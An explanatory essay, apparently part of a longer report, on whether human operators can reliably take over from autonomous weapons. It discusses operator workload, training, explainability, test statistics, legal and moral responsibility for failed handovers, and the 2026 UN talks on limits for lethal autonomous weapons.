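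Hobbs and Li credit Auto GCAS with saving 13 pilots in 12 F-16s, as does Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* states that 75% of F-16 deaths come from pilots flying into terrain and that the system can prevent 98% of these deaths. The laboratory and Lockheed Martin developed the system, so they have an interest in its reputation, but a rescue like the one in Arizona is hard to dispute. The Air Force is still expanding and upgrading the system, according to *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026).

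Auto GCAS returns control to the pilot once the jet is in level flight, whereas the munition would hand over to its operator with the problem still unsolved. Avoiding the ground is also a much simpler task than judging a target. The aircraft's height and speed can be measured, but no instrument measures whether harm to civilians would be excessive. The pilot certainly wants to avoid a crash, and rolling the wings level and pulling up works in most dives.

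Auto GCAS can also wait until the last moment to take over because the computer doesn't need time to understand the situation. A human does need that time, so a weapon has to request a takeover early, when the request is more likely to be unnecessary.

Weapon designers can still borrow part of the approach to enforce hard-coded limits, such as the edge of a munition's permitted area. Auto GCAS uses no machine learning, and engineers can inspect all of its logic. Hobbs and colleagues explain that such a monitor doesn't get harder to verify as the monitored system grows more complex. But the monitor would only break off the attack and wouldn't help anyone decide whether an attack inside the area was lawful.

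### Practise with failures

A crew that has seen its weapon fail is more likely to recognise the next failure. Puscas wants training to teach operators what the system does by itself and where it is weakest, rather than let them carry over habits from an older console. Hobbs and Li describe a 2005 chess tournament for teams of people and computers. An amateur with three fairly weak laptops won it after training with his programs until he knew their flaws, but one tournament is weak evidence that such training helps.

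Crews see too few real failures in ordinary service to learn from them. If the software fails once in 1,000 engagements, a crew would need about 10,000 engagements to see ten failures. Simulator training has to include failures much more often, which may teach trainees to expect them and override the software when it is right. The U.S. Air Force scientists note that people lose trust in automation quickly after a failure and regain it slowly. Instructors can reduce the risk of needless overrides by telling crews the true failure rate and including long sessions without failures.

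Training has other limits. Puscas reports that even carefully selected and trained people make more errors the longer they spend supervising. And if a weapon's software keeps learning in service, its failures may come to differ from those its crew practised handling.

### Give each person fewer weapons

An army can also limit how many weapons one person supervises. Suppose each munition sends four requests an hour and each request takes 90 seconds, so each munition takes up six minutes of the operator's hour. If she supervises six munitions and requests arrive at random, the other five keep her busy half the time, so a request from the sixth has about a 50% chance of waiting. With only two munitions, the chance falls to about 10%, but the army needs three times as many operators.

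The army could instead let the operator give broader orders, such as "search this valley", which take less time than steering each munition. The U.S. Air Force scientists expected this to reduce workload, but they warned that people lose track of events when a machine works through a long queue of tasks. They recommended involving the operator at each step, which uses up much of the time saved.

A limit is also hard to maintain in a large battle. War Room (2026), the US Army War College's online journal, argues that people under pressure to keep up with machine-speed systems will bundle decisions, defer too much to AI and change settings without permission. This is a prediction, but approval fatigue among programmers suggests it is plausible. Software that blocks the launch of a third munition would be harder to ignore than a rule in a manual, though commanders might demand a way to override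 it.

### Can an operator understand an opaque machine?

Many of these remedies assume that operators can understand a weapon's software if they have good displays and training. In *Perché pensare che gli esseri umani possano intervenire in una guerra basata sull'IA è un'illusione*, an essay in MIT Technology Review's Italian edition, Maoz (2026) calls human intervention in AI-based warfare an illusion because nobody fully understands how AI works internally. On this view, an operator who approves a target labeled "rocket launcher, 94%" doesn't know whether the network based its score on the vehicle's launch tubes or on the kind of field where launchers stood in its training images.

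Researchers in explainable AI try to answer this objection by making such reasons visible. A popular method, LIME, makes small changes to the input and records how the output changes. If hiding the field lowers the launcher score from 94% to 30% but hiding the tubes barely affects it, the operator has good reason to doubt the label.

The evidence on explanations is mixed. According to Puscas, most tools that explain an AI system's output make sense only to machine-learning experts. Explanations can reinforce a user's mistaken idea of how a system works and add to the workload in combat. They can also lead people to trust an answer that needs more checking. If the operator then stops looking at the video, this is worse than giving no explanation. Puscas considers real-time information about what the system is doing more valuable during operations than explanations after the fact, which are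 more useful for reviews and training.

An operator can sometimes catch an error without understanding the software. *measure what the machine does not what it means*, a response to Maoz, discusses a strike on a school that, according to a preliminary US military investigation, relied on outdated intelligence. The US commander confirmed that AI tools had processed intelligence during the campaign. Publicly available satellite images would have shown a sports field beside the building, so a person needed only the date of the record and a recent image to catch the error. The software's opacity is most serious when the operator has no independent evidence, such as when she has only the munition's grainy video and its label.

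### A test of reliable takeover

An army can also measure how often an operator and a weapon together reach the right decision, even if nobody can explain how the software works. The U.S. Air Force scientists wanted tests of decision aids to measure this combined performance. For handover, a convincing test would need several features:

- Handovers come without notice, after hours in which nothing has happened, and the operators are trained crews on what they believe is an ordinary watch.
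- Each operator has as many weapons, false alarms and radio calls as in combat, and testers jam or delay the link.
- In some trials the software makes a confident mistake and sends no request, so the operator has to notice it herself.
- Experienced commanders and lawyers agree beforehand which decisions are acceptable in each scene. Some scenes require an attack, or a crew could pass by always breaking off.
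- Testers score the quality of each decision as well as its speed. A quick wrong answer is a failure, and so is a right answer that arrives too late.
- The software also judges the same scenes alone, to show whether the human improved the result.

The number of trials depends on how rare failures must be. If the true failure rate is 1%, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is 0.99ⁿ. This falls to 5% when

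*n* = ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298

About 300 trials without a failure would therefore show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 1%. If one trial failed, the testers would need about 470 trials in total to show the same. Even a system with a true failure rate of 0.1% has about a 26% chance of failing at least once in 300 trials.

The trials also have to be independent. An operator who has just had one surprise will be alert for the next, so each watch provides only one good trial. With four-hour watches, 300 trials take 1,200 hours. If 30 operators do ten trials each, results from the same operator will be somewhat correlated. A correlation of 0.1 would make the 300 trials equivalent to only about 158 independent ones, enough to show a failure rate below about 1.9%.

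The result would apply only to the kinds of scene tested and the software version the crews used. If engineers retrained the classifier every month, the army would need another 1,200 hours of watches each month to keep the result current.

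## Who is responsible when a handover fails?

Even a crew that passed such a test would sometimes fail in combat, and someone would have to answer for the result. A criminal court can generally punish a person for a war crime only if they acted with intent or knowledge. An army can discipline a soldier for carelessness. A state can owe compensation for an unlawful attack by its forces even if no individual is guilty. People also blame one another morally, often before any court has ruled. One failed handover can involve all four kinds of responsibility, and each may fall on a different party.

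### Four failures above the barn

Suppose the operator doesn't answer the munition's request and it attacks by default. If she was asleep on duty, she is partly to blame. If she was busy with another munition's request, the commander who gave her six munitions is more to blame, especially if he knew that requests would arrive faster than she could handle them. But in either case, the munition attacks the people at the barn because someone decided, perhaps years earlier, that it should treat silence as permission. That person may have been an engineer following the state's own specification.

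In another version, the operator approves the attack and the people turn out to be the family that owns the farm. She made the final decision, but the law doesn't forbid every attack that involves doubt. *Out of the Loop* (Schmitt and Thurnher, 2013) puts the limit at the degree of doubt that would make a reasonable attacker hesitate, given the information available, the value of the target and the chance of another opportunity. An operator with a few seconds of video and a high-confidence label may have acted reasonably and still been wrong. An inquiry would then have to examine the commander's decision to rely on a ninety-second judgement, the designer's decision to show her the label, and the state's approval of both.

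The operator could also stop a lawful attack, for example if the vehicle is a rocket launcher and the people are its crew, who fire on a brigade an hour later and kill twelve soldiers. The law of armed conflict restricts attacks but rarely obliges anyone to carry one out, so the operator has probably committed no war crime. Any penalty would come from her own army. Her commander might share the blame if he never told her the brigade was nearby. The designer might share it if the display was too poor to show the launch tubes, and the state might if it sent her into combat with too little training.

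Finally, the munition may misclassify the scene as ordinary and attack without requesting a handover, which leaves the operator no decision to make. The commander can argue that he could not have foreseen the software's mistake, and the designer can argue that nobody can test a weapon for every possible battlefield. The officials who approved the weapon for the state can point to good test results. If all of this is true, a court might find that nobody had the required intent or knowledge, even though the same act by a soldier could have been a war crime. Lawyers and philosophers call this an accountability gap. The state can still pay compensation, but that doesn't identify anyone as a wrongdoer.

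### Liability for stepping in

In their Lieber Institute article, Jensen and Sharp argue that commanders who have no way to retake control "cannot be held responsible for an errant system". They compare some features of a weapon's design to unforeseeable weather, which can also change what a weapon does without making the commander liable.

This seems right about events after launch but too generous about the launch itself. An artillery officer can't recall a shell, yet he is responsible for firing it towards a village. Likewise, a commander can answer for choosing to release a munition that he knows he can't stop.

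Jensen and Sharp also want states to penalise wrongful interventions. If someone re-enters the loop and prevents the weapon from working properly, or makes it act unlawfully, that person should be held responsible. They make an exception for interventions that were justifiable in the circumstances, whatever the result.

The difficulty is that fear of a penalty could discourage the interventions they want to encourage. Let *p* be the chance that an attack is wrong. Let *A* be the penalty an operator expects for stopping an attack that turns out to be lawful, and *B* the penalty she expects for allowing a wrongful one. If she thinks only of penalties, she will intervene when *p* × *B* is larger than (1 − *p*) × *A*, which gives

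*p* > *A* / (*A* + *B*)

If the penalties are equal, she intervenes only when the attack is more likely wrong than right. If "the system recommended it" is a good excuse, *B* may be only a quarter of *A*, and the threshold rises to 80%. Suppose a wrongful attack does 100 units of harm and a missed target does 10. She ought to intervene whenever *p* is above 10/110, or about 9%. Between 9% and 80%, it is in her interest to let the attack go ahead even though she ought to stop it.

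Real soldiers also have consciences, and Jensen and Sharp's exception would help if operators trusted it, because an operator who expects no penalty for honest doubt has an *A* close to zero. But an operator may have only a vague suspicion to set against the software's recorded confidence score, and the people who judge her will already know what the launcher did next. Jensen and Sharp offer no evidence on how liability affects soldiers' willingness to intervene, so the size of the problem is unknown.

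A military could presume that stopping an attack was justified and punish only recklessness or bad faith. That rule would work better for a munition that can safely break off than for a ship under missile attack.

### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that a person in a highly automated system can similarly absorb the blame for an accident, despite having had little control over the system. This protects the technology's reputation at the expense of the nearest human operator.

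One of her cases is the failed handover on Air France Flight 447. In 2009, ice blocked the aircraft's airspeed sensors over the Atlantic, and the autopilot passed control to pilots who had mostly been monitoring it. One of them raised the nose, which put the aircraft into a stall. The angle of the wings to the airflow then became so extreme that the computer rejected the reading and the stall warning stopped. When a pilot lowered the nose, which was the correct response, the reading became valid again and the warning returned. The aircraft hit the sea four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze, killing all 228 people on board.

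The official investigation found several causes, but American news reports focused on the pilots. Elish explains that under certification standards, an autopilot is working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. Nobody certifies how the two interact. So when a handover fails, the autopilot has still met its standard, and only the pilot is left to blame.

A weapon that gives its operator nine seconds to respond could meet its specification in the same way. The log would contain a timely request, a working link and her approval, but no record that she needed longer to understand the scene.

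Handover can also make software look better than it is. In the earlier example of 1,000 targets, the software made about 30 errors on its own. If it refers the 50 hard cases to an out-of-practice operator who gets 25% of them wrong, the total falls to 22, but 12 or 13 of those errors are recorded as hers because the software passed her the cases it was worst at.

Courts don't have to accept this division of blame. In May 2026, a Paris appeals court convicted Air France and Airbus of involuntary manslaughter and held them "solely and entirely responsible" for the crash, according to AFP's *Air France, Airbus Convicted Of Manslaughter In 2009 Paris-Rio Crash* (2026). The presiding judge said the lower court, which had acquitted both companies in 2023, had overlooked the chain of causes within which the pilots acted. Prosecutors had accused Airbus of doing too little to warn airlines about the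 sensors, and Air France of not training crews for the icing. AP's *Brazilian grieving father says justice still missing after Airbus, Air France guilty* (2026) reports that both companies plan to appeal, so the ruling is not final.

The roles of the two companies resemble those of a weapon's designer and the army that trains its crews. But the verdict took 17 years, even though bereaved families pressed the case and the flight recorders were available as evidence. The family of someone who died beside a barn in a war zone would rarely be able to press a case or have such evidence.

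Elish's concept has limits. It concerns public perception of blame, not legal liability, though she thinks perception can influence liability. She also describes a case in which the operators escaped blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses because of a software error, while its display showed that it had delivered no dose. Investigators had months to find the fault before the story became public, and the lawsuits were against the manufacturer. An operator who receives a handover request is in a weaker position to avoid blame than those technicians, because she had a warning on her screen and a button to press. The concept also doesn't fit operators who deserve blame, such as one who ignores a clear handover request because she is watching a film.

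### Tracking and tracing

Meaningful human control is the contested standard that people must have more than nominal control over the use of force. In 2018, the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven proposed two conditions for meeting it. They adapted a theory of moral responsibility under which people are responsible for an action if it came from a way of deciding that was their own and could respond to reasons.

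Their first condition, tracking, requires the whole system, including its human members, to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances, so that it would behave differently if the relevant facts were different. They illustrate a failure with an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies but was detecting snow in the background. The munition with a profile for vehicles alone fails in the same way, because it attacks whether or not a family is standing nearby. A rule about people within fifty metres improves its tracking if the operator has time to respond to what she sees.

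Tracing, the second condition, requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understands both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. The condition isn't met if two people each have half of this understanding, which can happen in a handover scheme. The designer may know that the classifier is overconfident in snow but assume that the operator will catch its mistakes, while the operator may accept responsibility for every attack but assume that the munition will refer anything doubtful to her.

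Tracing can also lead back to an earlier decision. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car at the moment of the crash but is responsible for having chosen to drink. By the same reasoning, a commander who knowingly assigns an operator too many requests to answer is responsible for the ones the operator misses. Van den Hoven argued that operators should check in advance whether a system will let them do their duty, and that designers should make this check possible. But a junior operator may have no power to refuse a bad system, so much of this duty would fall on her superiors.

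Meeting these two conditions doesn't guarantee good conduct. A commander who deliberately uses an indiscriminate weapon to kill civilians can meet both, and so have meaningful control, while being clearly guilty.

### Three roles and nine seconds

Amoroso and Tamburrini, who write on the law and ethics of autonomous weapons, ask what the human is there to do. They assign the human three roles and argue that control is meaningful only if it fulfils all of them:

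- As a fail-safe actor, the human stops a malfunctioning weapon from attacking civilians or causing excessive harm.
- As an accountability attractor, the human has enough control for a court to convict them justly if the attack is a crime.
- As a moral agency enactor, the human makes sure that a moral agent, not a machine, decides whether people live or die.

An operator with nine seconds may be able to perform part of the first role. She can see that something is wrong and press the abort button without knowing exactly who the people are. This works if the weapon sends a request and can safely break off the attack.

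The second role is easy to fulfil on paper, since the log contains her name and the time of her approval. But the role is meant to ensure that punishment is just, and that depends on what she knew and intended. If she had no time to learn that the people were civilians, her approval makes her easy to blame but does not make her guilty of a crime. A rushed takeover can therefore appear to close the accountability gap while creating a moral crumple zone.

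The third role is filled least well, because an operator who simply accepts the software's label makes no moral decision. She might be able to make one in ninety seconds, at least if she already knows the area. Some people doubt that this role matters, because a person killed by mistake is no better off if a human considered the attack first.

### Lawful attacks without a human decision each time

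Schmitt and Thurnher, who taught law at the US Naval War College, deny that a human must decide on each attack. They accept that machines are unlikely to make subjective legal judgements, such as whether civilian harm is excessive, in the foreseeable future. In their view, people make those judgements in advance, when they program the weapon and when a commander orders it into battle. The software only applies "shut-down criteria", which determine when it breaks off or asks an operator for guidance. On this view, handover is one of the precautions people build into the weapon.

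The commander's legal responsibility would depend on whether the decision to use the weapon was reasonable. That depends on how accurately the weapon could assess its surroundings, how quickly they were likely to change, and whether its thresholds suited those surroundings. It also depends on how long the weapon went without human input, because the risk of an unexpected result grows with that time. A commander who sent the munition over farmland he knew to be inhabited, with no rule about bystanders, would be hard to defend. One who had good evidence that the farms were empty might have acted lawfully even if people died.

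McFarland, in *Minimum levels of human intervention in autonomous attacks*, agrees that the law of armed conflict does not require any particular type or degree of intervention. It already permits missiles that nobody can steer after launch. But the people responsible for an attack must remain able in practice to meet their own legal duties, so they need enough information about the attack and enough influence over the weapon. McFarland treats this as risk management, in which people watch for developments that make a violation unacceptably likely. An attack on an isolated warship might therefore need no handover, while one near a village might need a working link and an operator with time to use it.

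One argument for this position is humanitarian. Schmitt and Thurnher point out that an autonomous weapon might sometimes cause less civilian harm than one under human control, so a ban could put civilians at greater risk. If a rushed operator makes mistakes more often than the software, requiring her approval leads to more deaths, even though it provides a person to hold accountable.

The dispute is hardest to settle when the weapon doesn't signal for a human to take over. If a commander took every reasonable precaution and the software then made a bizarre mistake, a lawyer who judges the decision to deploy can treat the deaths as an accident, much like those caused by a missile with a broken fin. Amoroso and Tamburrini would object that the software, unlike a fin, selects targets, and that in a crowded, changing scene commanders often can't predict it well enough for their order to count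 as control over what it attacks.

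## Do the rules rely on intervention or on limits set before launch?

States have not agreed on an international rule requiring autonomous weapons to transfer hard cases to a human. The drafts they discussed in 2026 relied mainly on limits that people set before an attack, along with a way to switch the weapon off. To intervene, a person must be able to notice an error and stop it during the attack. A commander who sets limits must be able to foresee, before launch, which targets the weapon should attack, where, for how long and how many times, and whether civilians will be nearby.

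### Why limits ask less of the operator

Hard-coded limits don't depend on the weapon assessing its own competence or on an operator intervening. The munition over the farmland stops attacking after forty minutes even if its operator is asleep or an enemy has jammed the link.

A limit also caps the damage from an error that nobody notices. In the earlier example, a faulty weapon made about six attacks before its supervisor could stop it. If its software had allowed only two attacks per launch, it would have made at most two, however slow the supervisor was.

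Limits on place and time reduce the number of surprises, such as people walking up to a vehicle that matches the target profile. If *r* is the number of surprises per square kilometre per hour, the number to expect during a flight of duration *T* over an area *A* is

*K* = *r* × *A* × *T*

Suppose, for illustration, that *r* is 0.03 surprises per square kilometre per hour. A circular patch five kilometres across covers about 20 square kilometres, so the expected number of surprises in a forty-minute flight is 0.03 × 20 × 2/3 = 0.4. Halving both the area and the flight time reduces this to 0.1.

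In their 2023 report, the UN's experts called on states to limit the types of target and the duration and scope of operations, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*.

### What changes after launch

A limit set before launch reflects what the commander knew at the time. If people later come out of a barn, their presence does not put the strike outside its limits on place, time or type of target. If a vehicle's crew climb out and raise their hands, the engine is still hot and the vehicle still matches the target profile.

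The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives another example. An army uses a civilian bus to carry soldiers, which makes it a lawful target, but the bus goes back to carrying only civilians before the strike. A weapon programmed to attack that bus could stay within its area and time window and still kill the civilian passengers.

The law of armed conflict requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. They must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military, or that civilian harm would be excessive. Sari (2026) argues that attackers cannot fully discharge the duty to verify when they activate the weapon. If so, limits set before launch are not enough on their own wherever the facts may change in flight. The law asks only for what is feasible, and nothing becomes apparent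 when nobody is watching, but if that excused attackers, an army could escape the duty by building a weapon that nobody can watch.

Limits based on the presence of civilians are especially likely to go out of date. A commander can check before launch that the farms are empty, but whether they stay empty depends on warnings, roadblocks and luck. The software could check again during the flight, but it would need to detect people reliably.

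### Three controls together

In *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin et al., 2020), the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the ICRC proposed combining human intervention with limits set before launch. The report divides the measures into controls on the weapon, controls on its surroundings and human supervision. The right mix depends on the weapon and on where an army uses it.

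| Control | At the barn | Depends on |
|---|---|---|
| On the weapon | Only tracked vehicles, within one patch, for forty minutes | A clock, an accurate position and a good classifier |
| On the surroundings | Warning farmers to leave, closing the roads | The area staying empty |
| Through supervision | An operator who watches the video and can break off the attack | A working link, time and attention |

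Suppose that 100 attacks would go wrong without any of these controls. Limits on the weapon prevent 80 of them, keeping civilians away prevents half of the other 20, and the operator catches a fifth of the last 10, which leaves eight. Ten would go wrong without the operator, and 80 if the operator were the only control. The example assumes that she catches the same share of errors whether or not the limits would have prevented them. She may catch a smaller share of the errors that get past the limits, because nobody foresaw those cases.

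A weak takeover does less harm in a combined system, but the operator is the only one of the three controls that can respond to something new.

### What the UN experts agreed

The main talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its expert group spent three years on what its mandate called "a set of elements of an instrument". The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that 128 states backed the September agreement.

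The draft on the table that week had a paragraph on human judgement and control. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a statement that the campaign group read to the meeting on 1 September, lists its main components:

- A responsible chain of command oversees the weapon, so that a human can assess whether its use is lawful and ethical.
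- Operational restrictions cover matters such as scale, type of target, time, space and number of engagements.
- Only a human can change the weapon's targets and the parameters of its mission.
- People can deactivate or neutralise the weapon.

None of these requires a weapon to recognise a hard case and refer it to a human. The rule on changing parameters comes closest, because a human would have to agree if the munition's software calculated that it should search a second field. At the barn, though, the mission and target profile are unchanged, so the munition could attack without human approval. The last component gives people the means to stop a weapon but, as Human Rights Watch summarises it, does not require anyone to watch the weapon.

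States changed the text before they adopted it. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the final version still affirms that compliance with the law requires human control and judgement, and it restricts systems that cannot comply. But it no longer refers to design and development, ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability, and it covers only the law of armed conflict instead of all international law. Human Rights Watch blames "certain states, including Russia and the United States" for weakening the text.

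Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, described the result more warmly at a meeting the following week, according to a machine transcript in the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He said the elements require control and human judgement, specify how people exercise them, and address responsibility and accountability. They also include measures to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life, on the principle that people can understand how it will be used and what effects to expect. Neither his summary nor Human Rights Watch's account mentions handover.

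The placement of "human" in "control and human judgement" was disputed. Human Rights Watch had asked states to attach "human" to both nouns. According to the UN transcript, Türkiye's delegate said on the last day that the phrase, wherever it appears in the text, should not be read as requiring constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. Türkiye also said that the clause on mission parameters allows a weapon to act autonomously within parameters that a human has already authorised. This is one state's reading, but Türkiye joined the consensus on that basis.

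Campaigners had started from a more demanding phrase, "meaningful human control over individual attacks". Moyes (2016), in *Key elements of meaningful human control*, explains that his organisation, Article 36, coined it. The phrase requires control over each attack rather than over a mission, during which a munition might make several. The UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2026) listed a side event at the September talks with "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'" in its title.

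### Which weapons the elements cover

A few hours before the adoption, in den Bosch put on record the group's understanding that whether a system fits its description of a lethal autonomous weapon depends on what the system can do, not what it was designed for. Under the Pentagon's directive, by contrast, intended use determines whether some weapons count as autonomous.

He also explained an exception for a "specific group of targets". A weapon appears to fall outside the description if the people planning the attack have picked out the particular formation it is sent against. The description does cover a weapon that finds the individual targets itself when the planners have chosen only a category, such as tracked vehicles.

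When a brigade launches a drone swarm at a formation of tanks it saw twenty minutes earlier, the swarm may not count as an autonomous weapon under the elements, because the brigade chose the formation. If the tanks then scatter, the swarm has to identify which vehicles in a wide area belonged to the group. It is then doing much the same job as a weapon with a category of targets, but the exception depends on what people decided beforehand. The ordinary law of armed conflict would still apply to the attack.

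### A mandate to "develop" an instrument

The expert group recommended that the convention's Seventh Review Conference endorse the elements and decide by consensus how the work should continue. The conference, held in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026, gave the experts a new mandate for 2027 and 2028, according to Anews, a Turkish news outlet. They are to develop an instrument on how the law of armed conflict applies to autonomous weapons and recommend its legal form in 2028. It could become a binding protocol, though this is not guaranteed.

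The conference settled on the verb "develop" as a compromise because some delegations objected to "negotiate", its president, Julien Thöni, told reporters (Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* relays this from the Swiss broadcaster RTS). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said the path to a binding instrument was still open, Anews reported. The UN secretary-general had wanted states to conclude a binding treaty by the end of 2026.

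Russia's delegate had said in September that he saw no convincing argument for new restrictions or prohibitions and that autonomous weapons could reduce harm under the law of armed conflict. He called human control an important element in compliance but wanted each state to choose its own forms and methods. He also wanted the expert group to remain a forum for discussion.

In the UN transcript *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the United States delegate said on 3 September that the draft seemed to deal well with the need for both prohibitions and regulations, and that it looked like a robust basis for further work. His main concern was that the text should state existing law accurately and not present anything else as law. In November, however, both the United States and Russia opposed a legally binding agreement, according to RTS.

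Austria wanted negotiations to start at once. Its delegate told the September meeting that the agreed elements were well below its expectations because a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute. He warned that another mandate for discussion would not settle the open questions. At the conference, Austria, Brazil, New Zealand and four other countries proposed negotiations on a binding agreement, according to NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026). Ukraine, whose drones increasingly finish attacks without a radio link, was among the countries that supported a protocol or were open to one, according to the Ukrainian news site LB.ua.

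More than 95 countries spoke in favour of a treaty at the conference, according to the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots. In October, 163 states had backed a UN General Assembly committee's call to negotiate an instrument. But the convention works by consensus, so a few states in Geneva could block what most wanted. The General Assembly decides by vote, and Stop Killer Robots has named it as an alternative forum. A treaty made there might attract many states but not those with the most advanced weapons.

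The ICRC said it regretted that the conference missed the opportunity for "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". The ICRC had told the experts in August that their draft was a sufficient basis for negotiations, though it wanted to add one prohibition and one restriction.

### Certify the weapon, or hold the commander to the order

Some proposals would not require any human control during the attack. Mary Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy fighter pilot, argued in a 2019 article for "meaningful human certification" instead of meaningful human control. People under time pressure make poor decisions, so a human in the loop does not guarantee a good result. Cummings would require rigorous, objective tests to show that a weapon performs better than humans would in similar circumstances, and that it is protected against cyberattack.

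Her standard suits the cases where human takeover is least likely to work. An air-defence crew with nine seconds to decide gains little from a formal right of approval, but certification can give people months to examine the software before anyone depends on it.

Testing is difficult because there are so many situations to cover. It takes about 300 trials without a failure to show that the failure rate in one kind of scene is below 1%. Ten types of terrain, five kinds of weather, four patterns of civilian movement and five sorts of decoy make 1,000 combinations, and testing each one separately would take 300,000 trials. Software can simulate that many, but a simulation contains only what its designers thought of, and an enemy who studies the weapon will look for a combination they missed.

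Better average performance can also hide a worse kind of failure. If 1,000 munitions run the same software, the same odd-looking tractor may fool all of them, whereas 1,000 soldiers would probably not all make the same mistake. The weapons would therefore have to be certified for particular surroundings and kept within them by limits, and someone would have to notice when those surroundings changed.

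The September text seems to have moved away from this approach. The ICRC had called the draft's requirements for realistic testing and for adequately predictable and reliable targeting functions essential to meaningful control. Human Rights Watch reported that terms including predictability and reliability were missing from the final version. The chair's requirement that people can understand a weapon's expected effects is a weaker substitute, since someone can understand that a weapon is unreliable and use it anyway.

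A 2026 proposal would replace "meaningful human control" with "meaningful human command". This would shift the emphasis from an operator who steers or stops a weapon to a commander who decides to use it and is responsible for the order. Armies already work this way. A captain who sends a patrol into a village is responsible for the orders, the briefing and the choice of soldiers, but does not control each soldier's trigger.

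The comparison with a patrol holds only until the patrol leaves. A soldier who finds a family where the captain expected a gun crew can hold fire, call for instructions or refuse an unlawful order. The munition can hold fire or call for instructions only if an engineer provided for that situation, and it cannot refuse on grounds that its software does not represent. When command is exercised only before launch, a person can therefore be clearly responsible for an error that nobody is able to stop. Adding a working link and an operator would fix this but bring back all the problems of takeover.

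### Weapons that target people

Prohibition is the earliest limit, since it applies before anyone builds or launches the weapon. Stop Killer Robots wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people, as well as those that humans cannot meaningfully control, and to regulate the rest. The ICRC's proposed ban would cover any weapon that is "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons" or whose target profile represents people.

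The ICRC's argument is partly about how quickly a person's legal status can change. A soldier who is wounded or surrenders is no longer a lawful target, but may look almost the same to a sensor as one who is still fighting. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous attacks on people would not carry a significant risk of breaking the law. It also fears that police forces, armed groups and criminals would acquire such weapons. In a joint statement with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, Human Rights Watch (2026) also warns that algorithmic bias could make a weapon's mistakes harm some groups more than others.

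The ICRC's second addition would restrict the targets of autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, missiles, radars and warships. Unlike a school bus that armed forces have used, these objects do not become civilian when their use changes. Earlier drafts of the UN text included this restriction, but the July 2026 draft left it out.

Neither rule would protect the people at the barn. The munition's profile describes a vehicle, so it does not target people, and if the vehicle is a rocket launcher, it is military by nature. The bystanders' safety would still depend on a rule about nearby people, on an operator, or on a commander's judgement that the area was empty. The two rules would mainly remove cases in which the target's identity or status is likely to be misjudged, which are hard for software to refer to a human.

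### What limits cost an army

The military objection is that tight limits rule out autonomy in the situations where it is most useful. Soldiers on foot do much of the fighting in many wars, and irregular forces travel in ordinary pickup trucks, which are military only because of how they are used. An enemy that knew autonomous weapons could attack only purpose-built military vehicles could move its ammunition in civilian lorries.

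Geographic limits also work badly against moving targets, because enlarging the area to keep the target inside it also raises the risk of surprises. A tank that drives at 30 km/h for twenty minutes can be up to 10 km from where a scout saw it. A circular area five kilometres across covers only one-sixteenth of the circle the tank could be in, so if every point in that circle is equally likely, there is about a 6% chance that the tank is inside the munition's limits. Covering the whole circle would take sixteen times the area and raise the expected number of surprises in the earlier example from 0.4 to 6.4.

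Supporters of limits can answer that an army barred from autonomous attacks could still hit the lorry or the infantry with a weapon that a person aims. This answer is weaker under heavy jamming, when a remotely piloted drone loses contact with its pilot, especially for an army whose enemy ignores the rules. But a drone that only follows a target its pilot has already marked probably falls outside the UN group's description, because a human picked the target. The rules under discussion would let armies respond to jamming with such drones, though the pilot could not call off the attack once the link had failed.
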